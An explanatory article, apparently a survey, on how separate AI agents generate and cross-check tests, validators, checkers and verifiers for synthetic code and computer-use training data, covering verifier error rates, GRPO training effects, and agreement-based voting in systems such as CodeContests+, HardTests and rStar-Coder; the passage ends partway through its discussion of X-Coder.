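# Separate AI agents that write and check tests and verifiers for synthetic training data, and how reliable those checks are

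## How tests and verifiers become a training signal

A verifier is a program that checks a solution to a task, or the state the solution leaves behind, and returns pass, fail or a score. A test suite for new code is one kind of verifier. Other verifiers compare the last number in a model's answer with an answer key, or check that a spreadsheet the model edited has the right total in the right cell. Developers use these results to train large language models. The model attempts a task, the verifier scores the attempt, and the score determines what the model learns from it.

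AI agents, which are language models that work through a task in many steps with tools such as a command line, now write many of these tasks and many of the verifiers, and they make mistakes in both. Builders of training data therefore often split the job between separate agents. For example, one agent writes a model solution and another writes the check, and the builders add the task to the training set only if the two are consistent. How well this protects against mistakes depends on how developers use a verdict and how much harm a wrong one causes them.

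### Filtering and rewarding

*CUA-Gym* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a training task for agents that operate a computer from screenshots as a triple (t, s, r): an instruction t, a starting state s that a machine can reproduce, and a verifier r that scores the final state between 0 and 1. In a programming task, s might be a code repository with a bug and r the tests that fail until someone fixes it.

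Developers can use r as a filter. A strong model attempts the tasks, and the developers discard the failed attempts and train another model to imitate the rest. Wang and colleagues kept 3,578 successful attempts by Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and first trained their own models to imitate them. They then used r as a reward. The models attempted 10,858 tasks themselves, and the training algorithm made high-scoring behaviour more likely.

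This second use is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a term that comes from *Tulu 3* (2024), the report on a family of open models. Earlier reinforcement learning on language models mostly relied on a reward model, a second network that learns to predict which answers people prefer. RLVR replaces the reward model with a checking function. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, made the approach popular, according to *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies on verifier errors.

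Imitation needs only one good attempt per task, while reinforcement learning needs several attempts with different scores, according to interviews Barber and Denain held with people at AI labs and at the start-ups that sell them training tasks, 18 in all. One interviewee, a founder, said that labs behind the frontier lean towards imitation because large reinforcement learning systems are hard to build.

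### Comparing a group of attempts

The need for different scores comes from the algorithm. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *OR Else* (2026) traces to an earlier DeepSeek paper, has the model attempt the same task several times. Each complete attempt is a rollout. The verifier scores all of them, and the algorithm gives rollout i an advantage

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − r̄) / (σ + δ)

where rᵢ is its score, r̄ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's scores, and δ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Training makes the words and actions in a rollout with a positive advantage more likely and those in a rollout with a negative advantage less likely. Suppose 4 of 16 rollouts pass. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each passing rollout gets about +1.7 and each failing one about −0.6. Later algorithms change other parts of the update, but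 many keep this comparison.

If all 16 rollouts score the same, whether they all pass or all fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the task. Developers therefore look for tasks that the model solves only some of the time. *DAPO* (2025) describes an open training system that discards any task the model gets right every time or never, and keeps sampling until the batch is full. In *Qwen-CUA* (2026), a report on a computer-operating model from Alibaba's Qwen Team and Xlang Lab, the model tries each candidate task eight times before training begins, and the developers keep only the tasks it solves between one and seven times.

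When a model never succeeds at a task, the task may be too difficult for it at present, or impossible. For this reason, some of Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted to see at least one success in 64 or 128 attempts. A verifier that fails every attempt also produces zero successes.

Dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to tasks on which nearly all attempts are right or nearly all are wrong, according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). If only 1 rollout in 16 passes, its advantage is about +3.9, more than twice the advantage of each success when four passed. This is a sensible way to treat a rare success, but the algorithm uses only the scores, so a rare mistake by the verifier gets the same boost.

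### Why agents write the verifiers

People often write the verifiers for benchmarks themselves. *OSWorld* (2024), a benchmark of 369 tasks on an ordinary desktop computer, took nine computer science students about 1,800 hours over three months. Writing and examining the check for one task took about two hours, and setting up its starting state took about one more. The work is slow because each check depends on the internals of a particular program. To find out whether an agent has deleted Amazon's cookies, for instance, the script has to retrieve the browser's cookie data and inspect it. A newer benchmark, *OS-Omni* (2026), has 300 tasks that took about 2,400 hours to write and another 400 to double-check, or more than nine hours per task.

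Training needs far more tasks than that. *Qwen-CUA* used about 40,000, which would take one person working full time nearly two centuries at the pace of *OS-Omni*. Wang and colleagues built 32,112. The three-agent system in *SCALECUA* (2026) produced over 24,000, but the developers rated only about 3,000 as high-quality material for reinforcement learning. Outside computer use proper, *Scaling Verifiable Environments for Long-horizon Work Agents* (2026) generated 16,665 tasks from various professions.

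Barber and Denain's interviewees put the price of a task at $200 to $2,000, so 40,000 tasks would cost $8 million to $80 million. Math problems are much cheaper because they need an answer but no simulated office. DeepMath-103K, a set of roughly 103,000 problems, required about $138,000 and 127,000 hours of GPU time, according to *RLVE* (2025). Computer tasks are expensive to write by hand because the instruction, starting state and reward all have to match, according to *UI-Mate* (2026).

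Barber and Denain cite an estimate by the company Mechanize that developers spend around $2,400 on computing per task during training. Most of that is probably wasted if the verifier is bad, so even a cheap task can be poor value.

### The test oracle problem

Besides the cost, tests need a trustworthy source of expected results, which more labour only partly provides. A test case needs an input and also the output, or some property of the output, that a correct solution must produce. Inputs are easy to generate. For a program that should find the shortest delivery route through a set of towns, a few lines of code will generate a thousand random maps. The expected answer for each map is harder to get, because whoever supplies it must already be able to solve the problem. Software engineers call the source of expected results a test oracle, and the difficulty of finding a trustworthy one the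 test oracle problem.

One way to address this problem is to use a reference solution, a program or answer that the builder assumes is correct. But references contain errors too. Gupta and Joshi report that wrong references affect 11% of the solutions in HumanEval, a widely used set of programming problems, and about 20% of the labels in PRM800K, in which people marked individual steps of mathematical reasoning as right or wrong. People prepared both sets with some care, so there is little reason to expect much better from an agent that writes thousands of references unsupervised.

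The alternative is to check a property of the answer without knowing the correct answer in advance. *RESYN* (He, Weir and colleagues, 2026) builds on the observation that for many tasks a verifier is easier to write than a solution. For example, a short script can confirm that a filled sudoku grid obeys the rules, while filling the grid takes a search. The delivery route is harder to verify fully. A script can easily confirm that a route visits every town and add up its length, but this doesn't show whether a shorter route exists.

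An agent that writes verifiers often has little information to work from. In *Veritas* (2026), a system for generating verifiers, the agent receives the task statement and the starting state but no reference solution, official tests or labels, and it has to finish before anyone has attempted the task. Yin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *VerifierBench*, add that writing a check can be harder than solving the task because a solver needs only one valid solution, whereas a verifier must accept all of them and reject everything else. The agent therefore has to work out which features of a solution the task requires and which the solver can choose.

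### Error rates and what they hide

A verifier can pass a wrong solution (false acceptance) or fail a correct one (false rejection). Gupta and Joshi mention a mathematics checker that accepts answers that are off by one whenever the reference answer is 10,000 or larger. *Qwen-CUA* reports what seems to be a false rejection on a Mac benchmark, where the official evaluator gave the model zero on all 12 tasks involving the clock, although the recordings appeared to show it doing what the tasks asked. The paper keeps the zeros in its results because the discrepancy had not been resolved.

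The true positive rate is the share of correct solutions that a verifier passes, and the true negative rate is the share of wrong solutions that it fails. What is missing from 100% in each case is the false rejection rate and the false acceptance rate. The Youden index, J, combines them:

J = true positive rate − false acceptance rate

J is 1 for a perfect verifier and 0 for one that passes everything, fails everything or guesses at random. With pass-or-fail rewards, J is also the difference between the average rewards for correct and wrong solutions, so a low J means a weak training signal. Gupta and Joshi give error rates for two checkers on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems. A rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of correct answers and accepted no wrong ones, for a J of about 0.90. A language model judge rejected 16.2% of correct answers and accepted 33.6% of wrong ones, for a J of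 about 0.50.

None of these figures tells a developer how many of the solutions that passed are correct. That share is the verifier's precision, and it depends on the candidates as well as on the verifier. Take a verifier that passes 90% of correct solutions and 10% of wrong ones, so that J is 0.8, and give it 100 candidates at a time:

| Correct among 100 candidates | Correct ones passed | Wrong ones passed | Precision |
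|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 45 | 5 | 90% |
| 20 | 18 | 8 | 69% |
| 2 | 1.8 (on average) | 9.8 (on average) | 16% |

The verifier is equally good in every row. But on the hardest task, about five in six solutions in the filtered training set are wrong, because so many of the solutions the verifier checked were wrong.

A higher J does not guarantee cleaner data either. A stricter verifier that passes only 60% of correct solutions and 1% of wrong ones has a J of 0.59, which is worse than 0.8, yet its precision is about 55% when 2 in 100 candidates are correct. It may well be the better tool for imitation, since a developer can replace the discarded correct solutions by sampling more attempts, as long as the verifier does not always discard the same kind.

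In reinforcement learning, the same error rates can also reinforce wrong answers. Suppose all 16 rollouts for a hard task are wrong. With a perfect verifier, the group would have no effect on training. With a 10% false acceptance rate and independent errors across rollouts, at least one rollout has an 81% chance of passing. If only one passes, it receives the large advantage that GRPO gives to rare successes. Screening tasks with eight trial attempts offers little protection, because a task the model never solves would still show at least one apparent success 57% of the time.

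On easy tasks, false rejection is a bigger problem than false acceptance. If all 16 rollouts are correct and the verifier rejects 10% of correct work, the algorithm pushes the model away from at least one good solution in 81% of groups. False acceptance hardly matters on these tasks because few solutions are wrong. So a developer cannot estimate the damage from a verifier's average error rate without also knowing how often the model succeeds at each task.

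### Agreement, correctness and usefulness

Builders can most easily check that the parts of a task are consistent with one another. *UI-Mate* requires every verifier to give 0 to the starting state and 1 to a finished state that the task generator can reach, a check that can be automated for any number of tasks. Wang and colleagues use a similar test in a loop between two agents but concede that it cannot detect ambiguous instructions or impossible tasks.

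A verifier can pass the finished state and still be wrong. For example, it might look for a file name that the other agent happened to choose, and then fail any attempt that uses a different name. *UI-Mate* therefore has a later stage that checks whether the verifier captures the instruction or merely agrees with the reference. Yin and colleagues likewise say that in their own benchmark, a match between the verdicts and the labels they assigned in advance does not prove either correct.

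A more accurate verifier may not improve training much. Gupta and Joshi cite xVerify, which judges answers far more accurately than the rule-based Math-Verify. When researchers used xVerify as the reward, the trained model scored only 0.8 points higher than one trained with Math-Verify.

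## Dividing the work of test writing: input generators, validators and output checkers

Builders have divided this work furthest in competitive programming. A contest site such as Codeforces publishes problem statements with limits on the input and runs contestants' programs on hidden tests. Many accepted programs are public, but most of the tests are not. A builder who wants to train a model on these problems therefore has reference solutions but needs test inputs. Running a reference solution on an input gives the expected output, which mostly solves the oracle problem.

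The rest of the work consists of three jobs, which human problem setters also separate. A generator is a program that writes test inputs. A validator checks that each input obeys the limits in the problem statement. A checker decides whether a solution's output is acceptable. *Solvita* (2026), a more recent system, uses the same roles and adds a solver.

### How CodeContests+ builds a test suite

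CodeContests, an older training set of 13,610 problems, got most of its tests by mutation, which means randomly changing existing inputs. The changed inputs often break the problem's rules. For example, if the input must be a network without loops, changing one number can create a loop. *CodeContests+* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) removed unsuitable problems and used AI agents to write new tests for the remaining 11,690.

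The generator agent reads the problem statement, lists the limits on the input, identifies mistakes that contestants might make and writes a program that generates test inputs. It also writes about 20 commands for running the program with different settings. The agent writes a program instead of the inputs themselves because a short program can easily produce a network with a million nodes, which a language model cannot type out.

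One of the paper's examples is a problem about a garden of at most 200 squares, in which the solver must connect up to seven important squares with concrete while killing as few flowers as possible. The generator takes the garden's dimensions, the number of important squares and a pattern as settings. The commands produce gardens from a single square to the full 200, with the important squares in the corners, in a line, in a block or at random. Adding a meaningless label to a command changes the random seed and produces a new input. Running every command once gives an average of 25 tests per problem, and running each five times gives 98.

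A second agent, the validator, also starts from the problem statement. It lists the limits on the input and writes a program that reports which limit an input breaks, with the line number where possible. If any input fails, the system sends the error report to the generator agent, which revises its program and commands until every input passes. The system then runs the reference solution on the inputs to get the expected outputs.

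When the generator and the validator disagree, Wang and colleagues accept the validator's result because, they note, validator agents make far fewer mistakes than generator agents. They test the validator only by running it on the sample inputs in the problem statement, which should be legal. If the validator rejects a sample, the agent that wrote it has to fix it. This catches some validators that are too strict but none that are too lenient.

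### An error the validator catches and one it shares

Suppose a problem gives a list of at most 1,000 numbers, each between 1 and 100,000, and asks how many pairs of them are equal. A simple correct solution compares every pair. For the longest list, that means about 500,000 comparisons, which take a fraction of a second.

Now suppose the generator's setting for large inputs is wrong, and it writes a list of 100,000 numbers. The simple solution would need about five billion comparisons and would probably run out of time, so the test would fail a correct program. The validator prevents this by reporting that the list is longer than 1,000, and the generator agent corrects the setting.

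But suppose both agents swap the two limits and allow 100,000 numbers with values up to 1,000. The validator then accepts the oversized list. A faster reference solution, which sorts the numbers first, gives the right count for it, so the test enters the suite and rejects the simple solution. The swap also lets through wrong solutions, such as a program that crashes on any value above 1,000, because no test contains such a value. The sample inputs would reveal the mistake only if one of them included a value above 1,000.

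Published examples contain errors of both kinds. *HARDTESTGEN* (He, Choi and colleagues, 2025) includes a generator for a problem in which no number may exceed 500 million. The generator repeatedly multiplies a number by 2 or 3 and stops early only after the number has passed the limit, so it often writes invalid inputs that the validator has to remove.

The example validator in the CodeContests+ paper accepts some invalid inputs. It is for a map-colouring problem that allows at most 35 maps per input, but it never counts the maps. An input with 1,000 maps would pass, and a correct program might then run out of time. The validator also accepts two countries with identical borders, although the problem statement rules out overlapping countries. It checks for borders that cross and for corners strictly inside another country, and identical countries have neither. Wang and colleagues acknowledge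 that they have no automatic way to detect constraints the validator agent overlooked.

### Problems with several right answers

About a quarter of the problems on Codeforces have more than one right answer. If a problem asks for an ordering of n tasks in which each comes after the tasks it depends on, up to n! orderings (n × (n − 1) × … × 1) can be valid. A verifier that compares the output with the reference output character by character would reject all but one of them. Exact comparison can also fail when the answer is a single number. He et al. describe a problem that asks for one number divided by another, to within 0.001. A correct program failed the tests in TACO, an older dataset, because it printed a different number of decimal places from the reference.

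CodeContests+ has a third agent for this. If the agent decides that a problem has only one answer, it chooses a ready-made checker, such as one for whole numbers or one that allows small rounding errors. If the problem has several answers, the agent writes its own checker. The one for the garden problem adds up the flowers under the concrete and searches the grid, accepting any layout whose total matches the reference solution's minimum and whose concrete connects all the important squares. A script for the delivery-route problem could likewise compare a route's length with that of a reference route.

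Custom checkers are hard to write. In *Klear-CodeTest*, Fu, Yang and colleagues (2025) had a model write them for 700 problems and counted a checker as valid if its pass rate was above 95% on 100 generated tests. Only 334 checkers met that standard at first, and 426 (61%) did after the model reviewed and repaired its own work. The mistakes Wang and colleagues saw were mostly rejections of correct answers, the more damaging kind of error when a model has found an unusual but valid solution.

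### Testing the tests on known submissions

Contest archives contain millions of submissions that the sites have marked as correct or incorrect. Wang and colleagues sampled up to 100 correct and 100 incorrect submissions per problem, a total of 1.72 million for 10,166 problems. They then compared the verdicts of the old and new tests with the sites' labels.

Only 67.1% of the 1.18 million tests generated for the original CodeContests passed the new validators. On more than 4,000 problems, the old suite rejected at least 90% of the correct submissions and at least 90% of the incorrect ones, mainly because of illegal inputs and the lack of custom checkers. With the largest version of the new suite, nearly twice as many problems reached a given threshold for both the true positive rate and the true negative rate. Even the smallest version, with a quarter as many tests as the old suite, raised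 the number of such problems by over 80%.

The official verdicts used as labels can also be wrong. Codeforces had accepted one submission that printed 2 on an input from the new suite, where the correct answer was 3. When a suite is compared with official verdicts, catching this bug counts as a false rejection. Some of the measured errors may therefore be cases where the new tests caught a bug that the official tests missed.

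### Who writes what in the other systems

To build the HardTests dataset, He and colleagues used GPT-4o for all three jobs. One prompt asks for the validator and, where necessary, a checker. Another asks for the generator and includes the validator's code. Both prompts also include a correct program. The researchers found that this extra information makes legal inputs more likely. But a model that sees the validator's code can copy its mistakes into the generator, so agreement between the two is weaker evidence than if each had been written from the problem statement alone. The first prompt also lets the model leave constraints out of the validator if they would take too long to check.

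To produce expected outputs, HardTests runs up to eight programs written by people and requires two of them to agree on more than 90% of the inputs. The latest version has tests for 26,600 problems. Fu and colleagues give the dataset's size as 47,136, which is the number of problems collected before filtering. About 32,500 of the collected problems had at least one supposedly correct program and used standard input and output. For 6.6% of those 32,500, all the supposedly correct programs turned out to be wrong.

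Klear-CodeTest has no validator. An agent that is given the problem statement and an accepted program writes two generators, one for regular inputs and one for corner cases. The system runs two accepted programs on each input and keeps the input only if both finish within the time and memory limits and give the same output. In the example with equal pairs, this would remove the list of 100,000 numbers if either program compared every pair and ran out of time, but the illegal list would stay if both programs sorted the numbers first. The method can catch violations that no agent wrote a check for, but only if they affect the accepted programs. It may also discard some of the most useful inputs, which are legal ones that expose a bug in one of the two programs.

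*Themis* (Ye, Liu and colleagues) has a model write the validator first and then the generator, and runs a known correct solution to get the outputs. Depending on the model, the validator and the correct solution together removed 24% to 48% of the generated inputs, so an unfiltered suite would have contained many bad tests.

In *AutoCode*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2025) try to make the validator itself more reliable. A model writes 40 trial inputs, 10 legal and 30 that narrowly break a rule, and then three candidate validators. The system keeps the candidate that classifies the most trial inputs correctly. It chooses checkers in a similar way. For interactive problems, in which the solution has to send queries to the judging program, as in a number-guessing game, the system uses mutation testing. The model introduces small errors into the reference solution, and the system looks for the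 judging program that passes the original and fails the most altered versions.

This selection helps with careless coding but is less likely to help with a misread problem statement, because the same model decides which trial inputs are legal. If it swapped the limits in the example above, it would probably mislabel the trial inputs and choose a validator with the same mistake. The measured benefit was also small. With GPT-5, leaving out the selection step raised the false rejection rate from 1.2% to 1.3% for validators and 1.4% for checkers, differences well within the margin of error.

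*CodeHacker* (Shi, Yin and colleagues, 2026) uses an agent to attack the validator with illegal inputs that it might accept and unusual legal inputs that it might reject. The agent repairs the validator whenever an attack succeeds. It attacks the checker in the same way, using wrong outputs that look right and right outputs that look odd. Human experts had to step in for fewer than 5% of cases, mostly on hard problems. For example, a problem statement may guarantee that a network contains a route through every node exactly once, and verifying this is itself a hard problem.

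*VeriContest* (2026) replaces the agent's reading of the limits with a formal description that experts have checked, and requires a computer-checked proof that the generator always obeys it. This prevents the two agents from sharing a misreading, but it requires experts to spend time on every problem. Formal descriptions can also have gaps. In one problem about finding positions in a list, the original description of a correct output allowed nonsensical positions such as −9 and −8.

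### How accurate the suites are

The fairest comparison comes from Zhou and colleagues, who ran several datasets' tests on the same 195,988 human submissions, half of them correct, to 7,538 problems. The first three rows of the table give their results for the systems discussed here. The other rows come from each system's own evaluation.

| System | Solutions judged | True positive rate | True negative rate | Precision |
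|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeContests+ | Human, 7,538 problems | 68.4% | 91.4% | – |
| HardTests | Human, 7,538 problems | 74.2% | 87.9% | – |
| AutoCode | Human, 7,538 problems | 85.9% | 96.3% | – |
| AutoCode | Written by models, 720 recent problems | 98.8% | 98.7% | – |
| HardTests | Human, 800 problems | 93.0% | – | 79.1% |
| HardTests | Written by GPT-4o, 1,253 problems | 96.5% | – | 93.2% |
| HardTests | Written by Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, 1,253 problems | 91.7% | – | 79.2% |
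| Klear-CodeTest | Written by three DeepSeek models, CodeContests problems | 91.4% | 87.8% | – |
| Themis (best model) | Deliberately varied wrong solutions, TACO problems | – | 95.6% | – |

On the shared submissions, the original CodeContests tests had a true positive rate of 53.7% and a true negative rate of 92.3%. The new tests in CodeContests+ passed many more correct programs but caught slightly fewer wrong ones. This is roughly the expected effect of adding validators and checkers, which mainly keep correct solutions from being rejected.

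HardTests passes 74% of correct human submissions in one evaluation and 93% in the other. The two evaluations used different problems and submissions, and perhaps also different time limits or versions of the dataset. Given this 19-point gap, small differences between rates from separate papers are weak evidence of which method is better. AutoCode's two results are also hard to compare, because the second used newer problems, solutions by language models instead of people, and tests written by GPT-5 instead of o3.

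The precision of HardTests depended heavily on problem difficulty. For the small Qwen model, it fell from 95% on the easiest problems to 56% on the hardest, where few of the model's solutions were correct. The precision of TACO's tests on the hardest problems was only 18%. Across the three language models tested, HardTests improved precision over existing tests by an average of about 11 points. On human submissions, TACO had slightly higher precision (81.5%) than HardTests but passed only 80.8% of correct programs.

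The Klear-CodeTest figures are difficult to interpret. Fu and colleagues say they labelled a solution as correct if it passed all the available tests, including their own. Every solution labelled correct should therefore pass their tests, giving a true positive rate of 100% rather than the reported 91.4%. Whatever explains the discrepancy, the labels are not independent of the tests. The Themis evaluation includes no correct solutions, so a verifier that rejected everything would score 100%.

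### Doing without a reference solution

HardTests normally relies on programs written by people, but He et al. also tried a version without them. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote a validator, ten generators for small but tricky inputs, and a brute-force solution, which tries every possibility and is easier to get right than a fast one. The brute-force solution supplied the expected outputs for these inputs. It would be too slow for an eleventh test, which used an input of the maximum size, so a program passed that test if it produced any output before the time limit.

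The brute-force method was compared with AceCoder, in which a model writes 20 inputs and outputs directly and a second model's solution filters out the ones that look wrong. On 165 problems with 50 solutions each, the brute-force method still accepted 17.7% of wrong solutions, while AceCoder accepted 32.5%. Both rejected few correct solutions (2.2% and 2.6%). The paper attributes the difference to AceCoder's small, simple inputs, which slow programs can handle.

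### Legal inputs that expose no bug

A validator can show that a test is fair but not that it is useful. In another of He and colleagues' examples, the input is a row of up to 100,000 squares with different heights. From any square, you can keep moving right as long as the next square is no higher, and the task is to find the greatest number of moves. An efficient program goes through the row once, but a program by a Qwen model simulated the walk from every starting square, which can take billions of steps.

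The random generator produced long, legal rows, and the slow program passed them all. In a random row, the next square is soon higher than the current one, so every walk is short and the program finishes quickly. The program failed only on a row that descends from beginning to end, where each walk continues to the last square. GPT-4o wrote that row when prompted to imagine flawed solutions and find cases that would break them.

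Targeted inputs of this kind improve precision substantially. When HardTests used only small inputs that GPT-4o wrote directly, its precision on the Qwen 7B solutions was 42%. Adding the random generators raised it to 65%, and adding the inputs aimed at flawed solutions raised it to 79%. The true positive rate stayed near 92%. The validator screened the inputs in all three cases, so differences in legality cannot explain the improvement. But a model can target only the mistakes it predicts, and these may resemble the ones it makes.

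CodeHacker instead writes tests to break real programs. Shi and colleagues give their agent a wrong submission that an existing test suite accepts. The agent reads the code, runs it on small inputs to check for suspected bugs, and then writes a generator for inputs that should make it fail. An attack counts only if the validator accepts the input, the reference solution handles it correctly and the submission fails. Expert programmers examined 600 of the resulting tests and found that all were legal and exposed real failures. But the method needs a program already known to be wrong. Contest archives have plenty of these, while a model in training keeps producing new programs that nobody has labelled.

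## Using agreement to decide the right output when no reference solution exists

Contest problems usually come with human-written solutions that a contest site has accepted. A problem invented by a language model has no such solution, so the builder has no trusted program to run on the test inputs. Builders usually have a model write several solutions, run them all on the same inputs and see which outputs they agree on. The tests and solutions are then checked against each other, because the builder accepts an expected output if many solutions produce it and accepts a solution if it produces the expected outputs.

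### Grouping solutions by the tests they pass

The idea goes back to work on a slightly different problem. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *CODET*, wanted to pick the best of 100 programs that Codex, an early OpenAI model for code, had written for the same task. They had the model write tests too, up to 500 per task. They ran every program on every test and put programs that passed exactly the same tests into one group. Each group then got a score:

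score = number of solutions in the group × number of tests they pass

Suppose the model writes four programs for the earlier problem of counting the equal pairs in a list of numbers. A and B are correct, C compares only neighbouring numbers, and D counts how many different values occur more than once. The model also writes five tests. The last one is wrong because it gives two as the answer for a list of three 1s, which contains three equal pairs.

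| Test | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 → 0 | pass | pass | pass | pass |
| 5, 5 → 1 | pass | pass | pass | pass |
| 2, 1, 2 → 1 | pass | pass | fail | pass |
| 1, 1, 1 → 3 | pass | pass | fail | fail |
| 1, 1, 1 → 2 (wrong) | fail | fail | pass | fail |

A and B pass the same four tests, so their group scores 2 × 4 = 8. C and D each pass three tests, but not the same three, so each forms its own group and scores 1 × 3 = 3. The method picks A or B. It also identifies the bad test, because A and B fail it.

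If two more programs made C's mistake, their group would score 3 × 3 = 9 and the method would pick a wrong program. In practice, Chen and colleagues used the square root of the number of solutions, because they thought that passing more tests was better evidence than agreeing with more programs. The correct group then scores about 5.7 and the wrong group about 5.2, so the method picks a correct program. But one more program like C would raise the wrong group's score to 6.0, and the method would pick a wrong program again.

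The method assumes that the solutions and tests are independent random samples from the model. This assumption often fails because separate agents make the same mistakes. The method also assumes that wrong solutions are diverse, so that two of them rarely pass the same tests by chance. *UCoder* (2025) relies on the same diversity to train a model without known answers, by treating the largest group of programs as correct.

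With the strongest Codex model, the method raised the share of HumanEval problems solved with a single submission from 47.0% to 65.8%. Both counts contributed, since ranking groups only by the number of solutions gave 55.9% and ranking them only by the number of tests gave 58.4%. With the weakest Codex model, ranking by tests alone did worse than submitting one attempt (29.9% against 33.5%), probably because too many of its tests were wrong. *A Theoretical Analysis of Test-Driven Code Generation* (2026) treats agreement with other solutions and agreement with tests as two estimates of the chance that a program is correct. The two estimates would match for a well-calibrated model, but in the paper's experiments they differ even for frontier models, so it still makes sense to look at both.

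*SPARK* (2026) still uses the scoring rule and adds a tiebreaker based on measures of code quality. The tiebreaker may select the more maintainable program, but it is little evidence of which output is right.

Chen and colleagues also examined the 53 problems, out of 164, where the weakest Codex model had written a correct program but the top-ranked group was wrong. They attributed about 20% of these failures to causes such as ambiguous descriptions and missed corner cases, and the rest to the model misunderstanding the problem. One ambiguous task was to sort a list in an order that depends on "sum( first index value, last index value)". Three programs correctly added the first and last numbers and passed 158 tests, while four added up the whole list and passed 138. Because a group's score is its number of tests times the square root of its number of programs, the wrong group scored higher,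 276 to 274.

### When a majority is right

How far can a builder trust a vote? Suppose n solvers, where n is odd, each solve a problem with probability p, independently of one another. The chance that more than half of them are right is

P = Σ C(n, k) pᵏ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed over k from (n + 1)/2 to n

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k of the n solvers. With five solvers that are each right 60% of the time, the chances of three, four and five correct answers are 0.346, 0.259 and 0.078, which add up to 68%. If each solver is right only 40% of the time, the total is 32%. So voting improves on a single solver that is usually right and does worse than one that is usually wrong.

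Scattered errors reduce the yield much more than the accuracy. A program can be wrong in many different ways, and if every wrong program gives a different output, wrong programs never form a majority. The builder discards any problem without a majority and keeps the remaining 32%, all with the right output. On a yes-or-no question, all wrong answers are the same, so the majority would be wrong 68% of the time.

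Accepted outputs are less accurate when wrong programs agree with each other. Suppose again that each solver is right 40% of the time, but that half of the wrong programs give the same wrong output. Each solver then has a 30% chance of producing that output, which wins a majority on 16% of the problems. A third of the accepted outputs are now wrong, but a builder who checks only the yield would see an improvement, because the share of problems kept rises from 32% to 48%.

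A builder can also take the most common output without requiring a majority. If five solvers are each right 40% of the time and their wrong outputs never match, two correct programs are enough. The most common output is then right about 71% of the time if the builder breaks ties at random. This keeps every problem but mislabels about 29% of them. Two large synthetic datasets for competitive programming differ on whether to require a majority.

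### Requiring agreement on every input

*rStar-Coder* (2025), a dataset from a project led by Microsoft Research Asia, takes the strict approach. The project gave GPT-4o 37,754 expert-written problems with reference solutions and had it write 1,565,632 new problems that test similar skills. GPT-4o also wrote a generator and a validator for each problem. Each generator has settings for input size, which the project varied from 1 to 100,000.

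QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model from Alibaba, then wrote 16 solutions to each new problem, with long chains of reasoning. The builders ran all 16 on the same inputs, at least 50 per problem, and compared the outputs. If at least 60% of the solutions (10 of 16) agreed on every input, the builders accepted both those solutions and their outputs. For problems based on harder Codeforces problems, they lowered the threshold to 40% (7 of 16), which is less than a majority.

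Comparing the full sets makes chance agreement much less likely. In the pair-counting problem, a program that always prints 0 is right about every list without equal numbers, but it is unlikely to match another wrong program on all 50 varied lists. The requirement also removes some correct solutions, such as a slow program that no longer matches the others because it times out on the largest input.

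The builders kept 380,560 synthetic problems, or 24%. Some of the rest were probably impossible or ambiguous, and others were just too difficult for QwQ-32B. The filter cannot tell these apart, because all it detects is that the solutions disagree. The following table shows the chance that enough correct solutions agree, assuming independent solvers:

| Chance that each solution is right | At least 3 of 5 | At least 10 of 16 | At least 7 of 16 |
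|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 94% | 97% | over 99% |
| 60% | 68% | 53% | 94% |
| 40% | 32% | 6% | 47% |
| 20% | 6% | under 0.1% | 3% |

The method strongly favours problems the solver can already do. A problem QwQ-32B solves 80% of the time nearly always passes the 60% threshold, while one it solves 40% of the time rarely does. The lower threshold keeps many of the harder problems but also lets shared mistakes pass more easily. With 16 solutions, seven can agree on the correct output and another seven on the same wrong one.

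How much this matters depends on which model the developer wants to train. *rStar-Coder* trained models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, which are smaller than the solver, QwQ-32B, and problems that are easy for the solver can still be hard for them. Its 7-billion-parameter model scored about the same as QwQ-32B on 12 problems from the 2025 USA Computing Olympiad (16.2% against 15.6%). The filter is a bigger problem for a developer who wants to improve the solver itself, because it removes most of the tasks that the solver solves only occasionally. Reference solutions avoid this because the expected outputs don't depend on the solver. *rStar-Coder* could therefore keep expert-written problems even when all of QwQ-32B's solutions failed.

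Difficulty doesn't explain the whole pattern. Of the problems based on the USA Computing Olympiad, 34% survived, compared with 7% of those based on LeetCode, an interview practice site whose problems are generally easier. The format may be part of the reason, because LeetCode problems usually ask for a function instead of a complete program that reads and prints text. CodeWars also mostly asks for functions, and 8% of the problems based on it survived.

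### What the 96.8% accuracy figure measures

*rStar-Coder* tested the voting on 64 expert-written problems with reference solutions, using all 3,150 of their test inputs. QwQ-32B's solutions voted on the output for each input, and the winning output matched the reference solution's 96.8% of the time. When GPT-4o wrote inputs and outputs directly, only 12.7% of the outputs were right. This comparison changes both the model and the method, because GPT-4o is a weaker programmer than QwQ-32B and also had to work out the outputs without running any code.

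The dataset's accuracy could be higher or lower than 96.8%. The test took a separate vote on each input, whereas the real pipeline requires the same solutions to agree on every input and discards three quarters of the problems. That should make the remaining outputs more reliable. But experts wrote the 64 test problems, which had known solutions, while a problem invented by GPT-4o may be ambiguous or have no solution.

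The share of test suites with at least one wrong expected output would be more informative than the share of wrong outputs, because a single wrong output makes a verifier that requires all tests to pass reject every correct solution. An error rate of 3.2% amounts to about 100 wrong outputs. These could all belong to two of the 64 problems, leaving the other 62 test suites without errors, but if the errors were independent, only about 20% of suites with 50 tests would have none.

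### Keeping the most common output

*X-Coder* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses the more lenient vote. OpenAI's o3-mini writes the tasks, and DeepSeek-R1 and Alibaba's Qwen3-235B write the candidate solutions. For each input, the most common output becomes the expected one, however small its share of the votes.

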